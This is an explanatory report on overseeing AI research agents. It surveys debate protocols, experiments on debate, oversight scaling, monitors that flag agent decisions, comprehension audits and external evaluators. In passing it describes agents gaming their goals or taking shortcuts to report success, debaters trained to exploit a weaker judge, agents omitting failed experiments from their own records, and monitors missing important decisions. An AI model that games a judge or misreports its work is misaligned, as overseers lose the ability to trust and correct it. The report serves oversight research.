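Decomposition breaks the claim into questions that are easier to judge. For the honesty claim, an AI system might ask whether the score rose from 70 to 80, whether it would rise again with new seeds, whether the test measures honesty, and whether the gain would last outside the test. It then divides these questions further. To check whether the score rose, it might ask a person to mark which of 20 of the model's answers are honest, then compare those marks with the scoring program's. Once people have answered the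 smallest questions, the system combines the answers step by step into a verdict on the whole claim.

The method assumes that the small questions are easier to answer correctly than the original, and that there is a sound way to combine the answers. It also takes a lot of human time if people have to answer every question. For example, five rounds of splitting each question into four leave 1,024 small questions to answer.

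### Debate and the single disputed step

A debate can avoid most of that work because an opponent chooses which questions to pursue. One AI system defends the honesty claim, and another attacks it. Suppose the attacker argues that the score rose only because the model now refuses to answer more often, and the scoring program counts refusals as honest. The defender replies that the program excludes refusals. The attacker then points to an answer where the model wrote that it would rather not say, and the program gave it a point. The judge only has to read that answer and check its score, without studying the rest of the code.

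Checking one step can be enough because any argument for a false conclusion must contain a false step. If an argument has 1,024 steps, the attacker can say which half contains the error, then which quarter, and reach a single step after ten rounds. If every step is sound, the defender can answer any challenge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds, through mathematical analysis, that a judge has to inspect very few bits of a debate's transcript.

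The method assumes that an honest attacker can find the false step and that the judge will recognise it. It also works best if the conclusion depends on every step. If the program gave points for three refusals, the defender's statement about refusals was false, but the score might still have risen by almost ten points.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes both debaters can know that an argument contains an error without either being able to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says each range contains no factor. At least one of these statements is false, but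 an honest opponent can't tell which, so can't win by choosing a range to challenge.

This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also arisen in earlier experiments on debate. An AI research agent could cause it without intending to mislead, for instance by defending 5,000 lines of training code that contain a bug neither debater can find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. One system, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues within that subclaim, and a human judges the smallest question at the end. The prover earns points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and more if the error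 was larger.

Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of x up to its square root into four ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator cannot tell which one, so for each range it gives the statement "there is no factor here" a probability of 75 per cent. The prover picks a range at random and marks 75 as too low. It gains 25 points if the statement is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 75 if it is false. Its average gain is zero, so hiding the error does not benefit the prover.

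In the honesty project, an estimator that couldn't find a bug could assign a low probability to the subclaim that the code is correct. An honest prover would then need to supply enough tests to support it. But the estimator can also defeat some true arguments this way, if they depend delicately on many uncertain subclaims. The method therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if its argument is ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε.

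For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. This conclusion is stable with ρ = 4, so if each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most 4 per cent of the time. By contrast, an argument with 20 steps that must all be true has ρ = 20. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong at once, the argument fails 20 per cent of the time.

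If an honest agent has only an unstable argument, it will probably lose the debate even though its claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because the method can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. An earlier version of their proof defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of them later found and fixed the error.

### Experiments on debate

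Most debate experiments before 2025 gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate often helped in that setup, but it helped much less when the judge had all the information. Later studies have tested harder conditions and found mixed results.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two statements instead, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after).

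Debate therefore corrected many people's mistakes, but 42 per cent of the judges still chose the false statement afterwards, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Groups did somewhat better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined several people's answers by weighted voting. Most AI judges weaker than the debaters showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

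*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, which are closer to an agent's usual work. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers then added a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. They scored the judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

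| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change when the critic joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. In the successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected almost no additional correct ones. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test both conditions on problems with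 known solutions before relying on a critic.

Human judges can be swayed by biased arguments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with a debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 debates (62 per cent). They tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, although the sample was small. This suggests that a debate about research should, where possible, end with something the judge can inspect, such as a line of output.

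*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found no overall advantage for several simple methods of helping people judge a model that is usually right. It also reanalysed data from more optimistic earlier work and found that participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. That knowledge advantage will shrink as models improve. However, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with AI debate than with a single AI adviser, even when they held strong prior beliefs.

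Developers could also use debate to train models by rewarding whichever debater persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares this with ordinary training on another model's feedback. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking. They also cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

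None of these experiments had judges decide whether a whole research project's conclusion was sound. The tests on research papers, such as Litvak's, used reviewers instead of debates.

### What happens as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight changes when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They treated oversight as a game and gave the players Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about one point from every 11 games. They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one.

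With a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0 per cent in a search for backdoors in code, and 9.4 per cent in a wargame. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

These games have an opponent who is trying to win, so they may overstate how hard it is to catch honest mistakes. It is also unclear how many Elo points separate a research lead from the agents they oversee. The results suggest that a company should keep each gap in a chain of overseers small, but smaller gaps require a longer chain, which gives errors more chances to get through.

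### Judgement and overlapping doubts

Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to using these methods for overall safety assessments. The first is that some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgement. In the honesty project, somebody has to decide how relevant the test is to the model's behaviour in real use. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer from the judge makes the conclusion unsound even if all the other answers are correct.

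Bowkis and colleagues give the best reply, which is that a smaller question only has to be easier than the original. A person may find it hard to judge whether 50 test conversations resemble real ones, but that is easier than judging whether the model is honest. It is still unclear how often this works in alignment research. Stable arguments also help, because a conclusion that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can still hold if a few of them are misjudged.

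Their other objection is that no existing method properly combines uncertain answers whose errors are correlated. How much this matters depends on the argument. Suppose the honesty claim requires four subclaims to be true, each with a probability of 95 per cent. The probability that all four are true is then between 80 and 95 per cent, however their errors are related. But a safety assessment usually pools many results that point the same way. If those results share an assumption, overwhelming odds can fall to modest ones, as with the ten safety studies.

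Belief networks and a smaller set of condensed studies would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Prover-estimator debate would also partly help, because the estimator assigns probabilities to combinations of subclaims and can therefore represent that two of them are likely to fail together. It can do this only for a few subclaims at a time. Ten yes-or-no subclaims have 1,024 possible combinations, and the computing allowed for the estimator in the proof grows more than eightfold with each added subclaim. The estimator would also have to detect the shared assumption, or at least treat it as possible. Nobody has yet shown that such a debate can produce a reliable safety assessment.

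### Do AI companies use these methods?

Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether this is right depends on what counts as such a protocol, since AI systems that review other AI systems' work are already in use. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who includes automatic reviews among the safeguards at Anthropic's current stage of AI adoption. They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says that staff have no real choice but to have one copy of Astra read the output of another. Shared errors are especially likely in that arrangement because the same model produces and reviews the output.

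The claim looks more plausible for debate and decomposition. The debate studies described here are all experiments or theory, and none describes a company relying on debate to approve its research. However, companies publish little about how they train models or approve results, so one could be using debate without saying so.

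## What can an overseer examine instead of the output?

An overseer who cannot judge a result can still examine how it was produced. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook written by professors. A reader can assess the book's accuracy by working through its equations (an output-focused evaluation) or by finding out who wrote it and how they worked (a process-focused one). Most real evaluations mix the two, and people need more evidence about the process when they are less able to judge the output.

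Researchers get much of this evidence about each other without trying. They usually have reason to believe that a colleague wants to produce sound work, not just work that looks good. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system. People who can recognise good research by their colleagues may therefore be less able to recognise it when agents produce it, even if the papers look alike.

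Process evidence affects how much confidence an overseer should have in a result that passes an ordinary check, though it can't show that a particular conclusion is true. Suppose a reviewer passes every correct result and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. A result that passes review has a 77 per cent chance of being correct if half of the pipeline's results are correct, and a 97 per cent chance if 90 per cent are. Process evidence can come from the agent's past performance on questions with known answers, the records its work leaves, and what the people responsible for the work understand.

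### Tests on finished research

To build a track record for an agent, an overseer needs research questions with answers the agent has not seen. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that people completed after the agent's training data ended. These projects involve fuzzy judgements, such as which result to follow up, and the overseer knows how they turned out.

For example, a company could collect the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project and give an agent only the first half. The agent would continue the work, and specialists would compare its choices and conclusions with what the team went on to find. Human researchers could start from the same material as a baseline. The shadow evaluations were similar, except that the agents started from the question alone.

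Even 40 such projects would leave a wide margin of error. If an agent reached the right conclusion in 36 of them, its observed success rate would be 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 76 to 97 per cent.

Suitable projects are scarce because each new model's training data ends later. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some of these experiments on weaker, older models, for which more research counts as new. A developer could also remove two years of AI research from a model's training text and ask the model to make the same discoveries. That would be expensive, so a company could do it only a few times. Either test fails if the answer leaks, as it probably did when GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method it was supposed to invent.

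The answers may also be wrong. If the original team misread its results, an agent that read them correctly would lose marks.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

An overseer mostly wants to rely on agents for questions that nobody has answered yet. Bowkis and colleagues discuss an agent that must design an experiment to test whether a model is honest. Few people can reliably judge such a design, so developers might instead train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a task that is easy to score. They would hope that an agent that predicts well has learned what makes models honest.

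For this to work, agents that do well on the easier task must also do well on the harder one, both in training and in real use. The agent's performance must also not drop when it moves from training to real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this second condition, because developers can keep training the agent on data from its actual work.

Their main objection is that nobody can measure whether skill at predicting test results carries over to designing experiments. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent can learn to predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. To find out, somebody would have to grade the designs, which people already do badly.

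Suppose a project raises 100 questions, and people can check the agent's answers to 80 of them. If 76 of those answers are correct, the agent's total is between 76 and 96 out of 100. Testing it on more checkable questions would not narrow that range.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is weak evidence for the optimists' hope that training on ever more checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks people judge badly. They reason that people judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models directly on those judgements. They suggest either understanding how models generalise well enough to predict it, or getting better at judging the hard tasks, for instance through debate.

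### Handing the decision to an agent

A company could go further and let AI systems decide which results to trust. This may happen by default. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, they do as much work as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day, and a person who approves the results has little influence over which ones the company trusts.

A deliberate handover to AI agents would be safer than continued human oversight if the agents were both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. They would have to be more capable in every respect that matters for the task, including foreseeing the effects of their actions and noticing where they might be wrong. To be trustworthy, they would have to remain as safe throughout the task as they appeared in tests. People also make mistakes and leak secrets, so meeting these conditions would show that the handover was safer than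 human oversight, but not that it was safe.

The company could gather evidence that the agents are capable by watching them work alongside its staff for months and by having them rediscover research removed from their training data. It is harder to establish that they are trustworthy. One argument is that an agent that behaves safely in tests will probably behave safely in similar work, unless it is deliberately hiding its aims. But the handover might cover years' worth of research, and no test is that long. The agents could extend the tests themselves, making each round slightly harder than the last, but nobody knows whether they would correct their errors faster than new ones built up.

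The objection from Bowkis and colleagues applies here too, and makes the capability condition harder to meet than it looks. Staff can see that an agent writes better code than they do, and might find that it keeps winning arguments about what an experiment means. But an agent trained on human approval may win arguments because it is persuasive. If later experiments show it was right, they are good evidence of its judgement on questions that experiments can settle. The company would still have no score for the agent's predictions about a much more capable model.

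### The trail of work

In the filtering project, the trail would include the agents' logs, the thirty versions of the filter, all the training runs and the files of raw scores. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda for keeping people in charge of groups of agents, lists what a reviewer needs to learn from such material, including the key decisions and the reasons for them, the dead ends, and the approaches nobody tried. The reviewer also needs to know whether the agents kept to the original goal or took shortcuts to report a success.

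This is harder in exploratory work. When agents branch out from one finding to many new experiments, one missed error can invalidate a whole branch, and a reviewer who finds it several steps later may struggle to trace its source. According to the agenda, researchers already have trouble managing a handful of agents and fail to notice when agents game their goals. The agenda contains proposals but no results.

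Who keeps the record matters as much as what is in it. An agent that lists its own experiments may leave out the failures, but the list will be complete, whatever the agent reports, if the system that starts every training run also records each one. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* also proposes storing results so that agents cannot change them, or so that any change leaves a trace.

The record can then link each reported number to its source. For the two-point gain, a link would lead to the file of raw scores, the version of the analysis script, and the settings and seeds of the ten training runs. A reviewer who doubts the number could open the file in a minute instead of searching for it. The links expose numbers that have no source or come from the wrong run. They don't show that the raw scores measure the right thing or that the conclusion follows from the number, and most of the mistakes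 on alphaXiv were in the conclusions.

A complete trail is too long to read, so reviewers need help finding the important parts. One way is to start from a doubt. For example, a research lead who thinks the honesty test may count refusals as honest answers could ask whether the agents considered this, and an AI system could point to the passage in the logs where they did. The lead would only have to read that passage. This works if each claim rests on evidence that someone can check without reading everything else, and if the lead thinks of the right doubt.

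### Finding the decisions that need a person

An AI monitor could instead raise the doubts itself, by picking out the decisions in an agent's work that a person should verify. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors can do this, using a software engineering benchmark with three parts of 100 cases each.

In one part, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor had to find the choices in the finished program that the description no longer specified. For example, if the description doesn't say how to score unanswered questions, the choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking of models. In another part, they changed a program's behavior without making any existing test fail, such as by replacing an exact comparison of answers with a looser one. The last part used real sessions in which a user had objected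 to something a coding agent did. The monitor saw only what happened before the objection and had to identify the decision that the user objected to.

The team also built a tool that organises the evidence before the monitor reads it. In a session record, it groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and how the agent responded. In a program, it links conditions, operations and results. Each item keeps a reference to the original text or code. The grouping follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it can't introduce a model's misreadings, although the monitor still has to interpret what it reads.

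The team tested eight models, and their scores give these averages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the monitor had to do | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Identify requirements missing from the description | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Find the code that someone had changed | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Explain what the change did | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Identify the decision a user later objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 |
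| Cite at least one correct piece of evidence for it | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The tool helped monitors find changed code much more than it helped them understand it. Sun and colleagues conclude that locating evidence and interpreting a decision are separate skills. Even with the tool, monitors cited no correct evidence in almost half of the real sessions. An overseer who checked only the decisions the monitors flagged would miss many important ones.

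Longer sessions made this worse. For three of the models, the share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42 per cent in the longest third. With the tool, the share in the longest third was about 53 per cent. The sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and agents that work for several days produce far more.

The real sessions may make the task look easier than it is, because that part of the benchmark contains only decisions that a user noticed and disliked, so it would leave out an unfair comparison that nobody spotted. Two AI models graded the answers in three of the table's five rows, and one of them was an earlier version of a monitor under test.

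Sun and colleagues then added the tool to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks with known problems. In one, validation data had leaked into training. In another, a new method had received a larger search budget than the method it was compared with. In a third, the way the program assigned random seeds had changed. In a fourth, a connection test had only read an old saved response. In the fifth, the plan didn't specify whether to optimise accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases that a system finds). Codex disclosed all five problems to the user with the tool's review and none without it.

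These are the errors an overseer most needs to hear about, so the result is encouraging. But the five tasks were chosen because they contain a problem, so they can't show how often the review would raise false alarms in ordinary work.

### What the responsible people understand

Records are of little use if nobody understands them. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research to test whether they understand it. If the team fails, nothing that depends on the work is released.

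The auditors examine "contributions". A contribution is a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which someone is accountable. It could be an experiment and its conclusion, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, even if agents carried out hundreds of runs.

Auditors would first spend time inside the company learning how its systems work. They would then follow its research and choose contributions to audit within a fixed budget. They would pick some at random, to estimate how common failures are, and others because they were important or had warning signs such as very little human review. Auditors would study the code, results and decision records before telling the team that its work was under review. They could drop a case if the risk was low or there was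 good evidence of understanding, but they would have to explain why in writing, and they could not drop a case chosen at random.

The team would get short notice of the meeting, which might last 90 minutes and would resemble a doctoral oral exam. Team members could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They would also have to disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

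The required depth of understanding depends on the subject:

| Depth | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, how the work was done | Someone can answer any question adequately |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Someone can show that they considered the question properly |
| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

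At least one person on the team must understand each important aspect of the work, but no one has to understand all of it. In the filtering project, auditors might ask why the filter drops pages that overlap by 80 per cent, what it does to pages full of formulas, and what happened to the other twenty-nine versions. A research lead who had only glanced at the chart could not answer these questions, so the team would pass only if a colleague could.

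The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap causes a failure, and the company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes it. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work goes on hold as if it had failed. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release systems and force it to withdraw affected ones. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

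Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases. One team answers questions about its overall design well but fails on a follow-up question. Another took a shortcut to meet a deadline but passes because it can explain exactly what it put off. Under their rules, an error of scientific judgement also doesn't count as a failure of understanding, although the auditors should point it out. A team could therefore pass while drawing the wrong conclusion from an experiment it understands completely. The audit shows that someone is in a position to notice a mistake, but not that the work is free of mistakes.

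### Would comprehension audits work?

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. Their best indirect evidence is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less on automated advice. Bodkin and colleagues expect researchers to study their agents' work more closely if any of it might come up in an audit.

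They propose a three-month pilot with two full-time auditors, who would carry out 22 audits and have no power to halt work. One criterion for success would be that two auditors, grading each case separately, agree at least 90 per cent of the time. If the audits found no gaps, however, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed gaps in their understanding.

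The most obvious objection is cost. The authors reply that auditing only a sample and limiting the time each team must spend keep the burden modest. The pilot would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time and about 150 hours of staff time, not counting initial training and setting up access. At $150 an hour, the total is $172,500, about what the median OpenAI researcher's agents used in 72 days at October's rate. A leading company can afford this, though a halted release could cost far more. Qualified auditors are harder to find, and the authors accept that the method may not spread easily beyond the largest companies.

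Another worry is that people will cram. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unscripted follow-up questions and the ban on AI-generated answers to make this difficult. Auditors would also look for documents from the time of the work that support what the team tells them. Failures must not affect anyone's performance review, which reduces the incentive to cheat. Cramming before the work is approved would be fine, since the company wants people to understand the work at that point. But auditors may not be able to reliably distinguish understanding gained before approval from a week of intensive study afterwards, and only a trial would show whether they can.

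The objection about independence is harder to answer. Auditors who depend on a company for income, or even just access, have a reason to overlook its failures. The authors suggest rotating auditors, having a separate board supervise them and, ideally, passing a law that requires audits and stops companies from choosing their own auditor. They concede that without such a law, the few organisations able to do the work depend on the goodwill of a handful of companies, which puts their independence in doubt.

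### Learning from missed defects

A company can also study the errors that got past its checks. Chan and colleagues (2026), whose proposal Bodkin and colleagues summarise, suggest regular retrospectives. For each defect found, the company would record its severity, how long it took to discover, and how much review it had received from people and from AI systems.

Suppose a company later finds serious defects in 10 of 1,000 changes that people reviewed and in 80 of 4,000 that only AI systems reviewed. The defect rates of 1 and 2 per cent suggest that human review catches more. If people had reviewed the riskier changes, the advantage of human review would be even larger than these rates indicate. How long a defect goes unnoticed also matters, because if a faulty evaluation script took 60 days to discover, the team would have to recheck every result that used it.

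Retrospectives measure actual failures of oversight, unlike most of the evidence in this section. But they include only defects that somebody eventually found, and they come too late to prevent the harm. Bodkin and colleagues also object that Chan's team sets no level at which a company would have to stop. Retrospectives and comprehension audits could support each other, since a series of defects found late in one group's work would be a good reason to audit that group.

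### What outsiders can inspect

Most of this evidence is inside AI companies, so outsiders can use it only if the companies allow it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing external evaluators with employee-like access inside AI laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic has begun using embedded evaluators. The first it named was the consulting company Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

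In October, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit, received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that their access is roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can publicly disclose any removal and whether it agreed. At that point, METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

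In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up. The reported figure of 100,000 flagged logs at Anthropic supports his objection. If the six split the logs between them, spent ten minutes on each and did nothing else, they would need about 347 working days.

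Auditors don't have to read everything. At the pace of the proposed pilot, six auditors could carry out 66 comprehension audits in three months. If 5 per cent of contributions would fail an audit, 66 random audits would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. Six people could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, though probably not a single dangerous mistake. However, Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company's commitment includes testing what staff understand. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that access is not enough without evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

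OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in late September and does not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes it will lead to fuller access.

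On 30 November, 10 Downing Street announced that the UK AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards had not appeared by the start of December, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* still described them as expected. The British government wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks, but it has not announced whether the standards will cover research logs, discarded runs or staff's understanding.

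They would be voluntary in any case, as is the evaluators' access. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. In a November essay, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including auditing and independent evaluators. Such a law could give outsiders access that a company could not withdraw.

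## Which research claims can be left unverified without harm?

Even an overseer with full access to a pipeline has to leave most of its claims unchecked. Many can safely stay unchecked, because an error would do no harm or somebody would find it in time. Only decision-relevant claims need attention, meaning claims whose falsity would change what the overseer does. How much attention they need depends on how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm an error would do.

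### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a claim is wrong with probability p. A wrong claim causes a loss L unless a later stage of the work catches the error first, which happens with probability r. Without a check, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L. A check that finds a share s of errors reduces this to p × (1 − s) × (1 − r) × L. The difference is what the check saves, so it is worth making when

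p × s × (1 − r) × L > the cost of the check.

The formula ignores false alarms and the cost of correcting an error, which both make a check worth somewhat less.

The closest published version is an economics paper, Kuhle's *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), which models readers who can verify a paper, trust it or ignore it. Verifying is better for them than trusting when the expected damage from a wrong result exceeds the cost of checking. If checks find only some errors, the expected saving is p × s × L. The model has no r because it includes no later stage that could catch an error.

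Two invented cases show how much r and L matter. In the first, an agent suggests a learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Such suggestions are often poor, and a bad one could waste a $20,000 training run. But the team watches the model's scores and would almost always notice the problem early enough to avoid the loss.

In the other case, an agent edits the code that grades a safety evaluation, and the company uses the scores to decide whether to release a model. The edit is short and probably correct, but nobody is likely to look at the grading again before the release.

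| | Training setting | Edit to the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Share of errors the check finds (s) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance that a later stage catches the error (r) | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Loss otherwise (L) | $20,000 | $10 million |
| Value of the check | $270 | $144,000 |

The agent is 15 times as likely to get the setting wrong as the edit, but checking the edit is worth more than 500 times as much. At $150 an hour, it is worth paying an expert for up to 960 hours, or nearly six months of work, to check the edit, but for less than two hours to check the setting.

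Reading a short edit takes less than 960 hours, so the $144,000 is only an upper limit. A second review adds value only by finding errors the first missed. If the first found 80 per cent of the errors and the second would find half of the rest, the second is worth 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $18,000.

No check can be worth more than L, because the other factors are at most 1. Comparing large models with and without the copy-removing filter costs $24 million, so it could be worth doing only if a wrong decision about the filter would cost more than that.

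Checking one claim takes time the reviewer could have spent checking others, and this tradeoff gets worse as agents produce more work. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of time, and authors write more as writing takes less effort. Readers then verify a shrinking share of papers. They trust authors with good reputations and ignore the rest.

Suppose a wrong result does twice as much damage as a correct one does good. Once the effort of a check is worth two-thirds as much as a correct result, readers stop checking and use the work of authors who are right at least two-thirds of the time. An overseer with too few reviewers may therefore be right to skip a check, even though the shortage makes the claim no safer. The company could avoid the shortage by hiring more reviewers or slowing its agents down.

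### Claims an overseer can usually leave

Research ideas can go unverified without harm until somebody acts on them. If an agent proposes forty research questions, the research lead only has to check the one they pick, even if the rest are bad. The others are harmless unless agents treat them as findings, for example by copying them into notes that other agents read as background.

An overseer can also leave a claim unverified if a later, independent measurement will test it, because r is then close to 1. Examples are the training setting and a prediction that a change will make a program faster, which the next timed run will confirm or refute. In the filtering project, a new mathematics test for the large model would be independent of the agent's claim, but rerunning the agent's own scoring script would not be.

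A pipeline that keeps running experiments does not necessarily have a high r. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run a full experimental loop on their own. Seven of them only rerun experiments mechanically. The developers of an eighth say it uses a stronger test, but no outsider has confirmed this. The only system with external validation inside the loop predates language-model agents.

Reversible choices usually have a small L. If an agent picks an awkward file format, the team loses only the time it takes to change it later. But the loss grows until somebody notices. A mistake that costs $500 to undo, plus $200 for each day it remains, costs $700 after one day and $12,500 after sixty. The consequences may also be harder to reverse than the choice itself. A team can restore its old grading code in a minute, but it can't get back the downloaded copies of a model it published because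 of a wrong score.

An explanation doesn't need checking if no decision depends on it. Suppose an agent reports that method A beats method B because A reduces overfitting. If the company adopts A for its scores, and would do so whatever the reason for them, a wrong explanation does no harm. But the explanation needs checking before the company relies on it to spend $50,000 on other ways of reducing overfitting.

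### Claims that need a check

A wrong overall safety assessment can lead a company to release a dangerous model, so L is very large. The release follows directly from the assessment, so r is small. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the harm may come before any later work reveals the mistake.

Checking a few of an assessment's claims may provide little reassurance. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much a reader learns when an assessment passes a partial check. Suppose an assessment is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly two false claims, and a reviewer checks five claims at random and finds no errors. If the assessment makes 10 claims, the probability that it is sound rises from 50 to 82 per cent. If it makes 80, the probability rises only to 53 per cent.

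How sure the reviewer has to be depends on the stakes. If the harm from accepting a bad report is nine times the benefit of accepting a good one, the reviewer should be at least 90 per cent sure. That means checking seven claims in a report with ten, or 53 in a report with 80. If the harm is 999 times the benefit, the reviewer should be 99.9 per cent sure and has to check 77 of the 80 claims. The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges every claim correctly, so a reviewer who makes mistakes will be less sure after the same number of checks. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either checking more claims as documents grow or limiting their length. A short safety assessment likewise leaves fewer claims to check.

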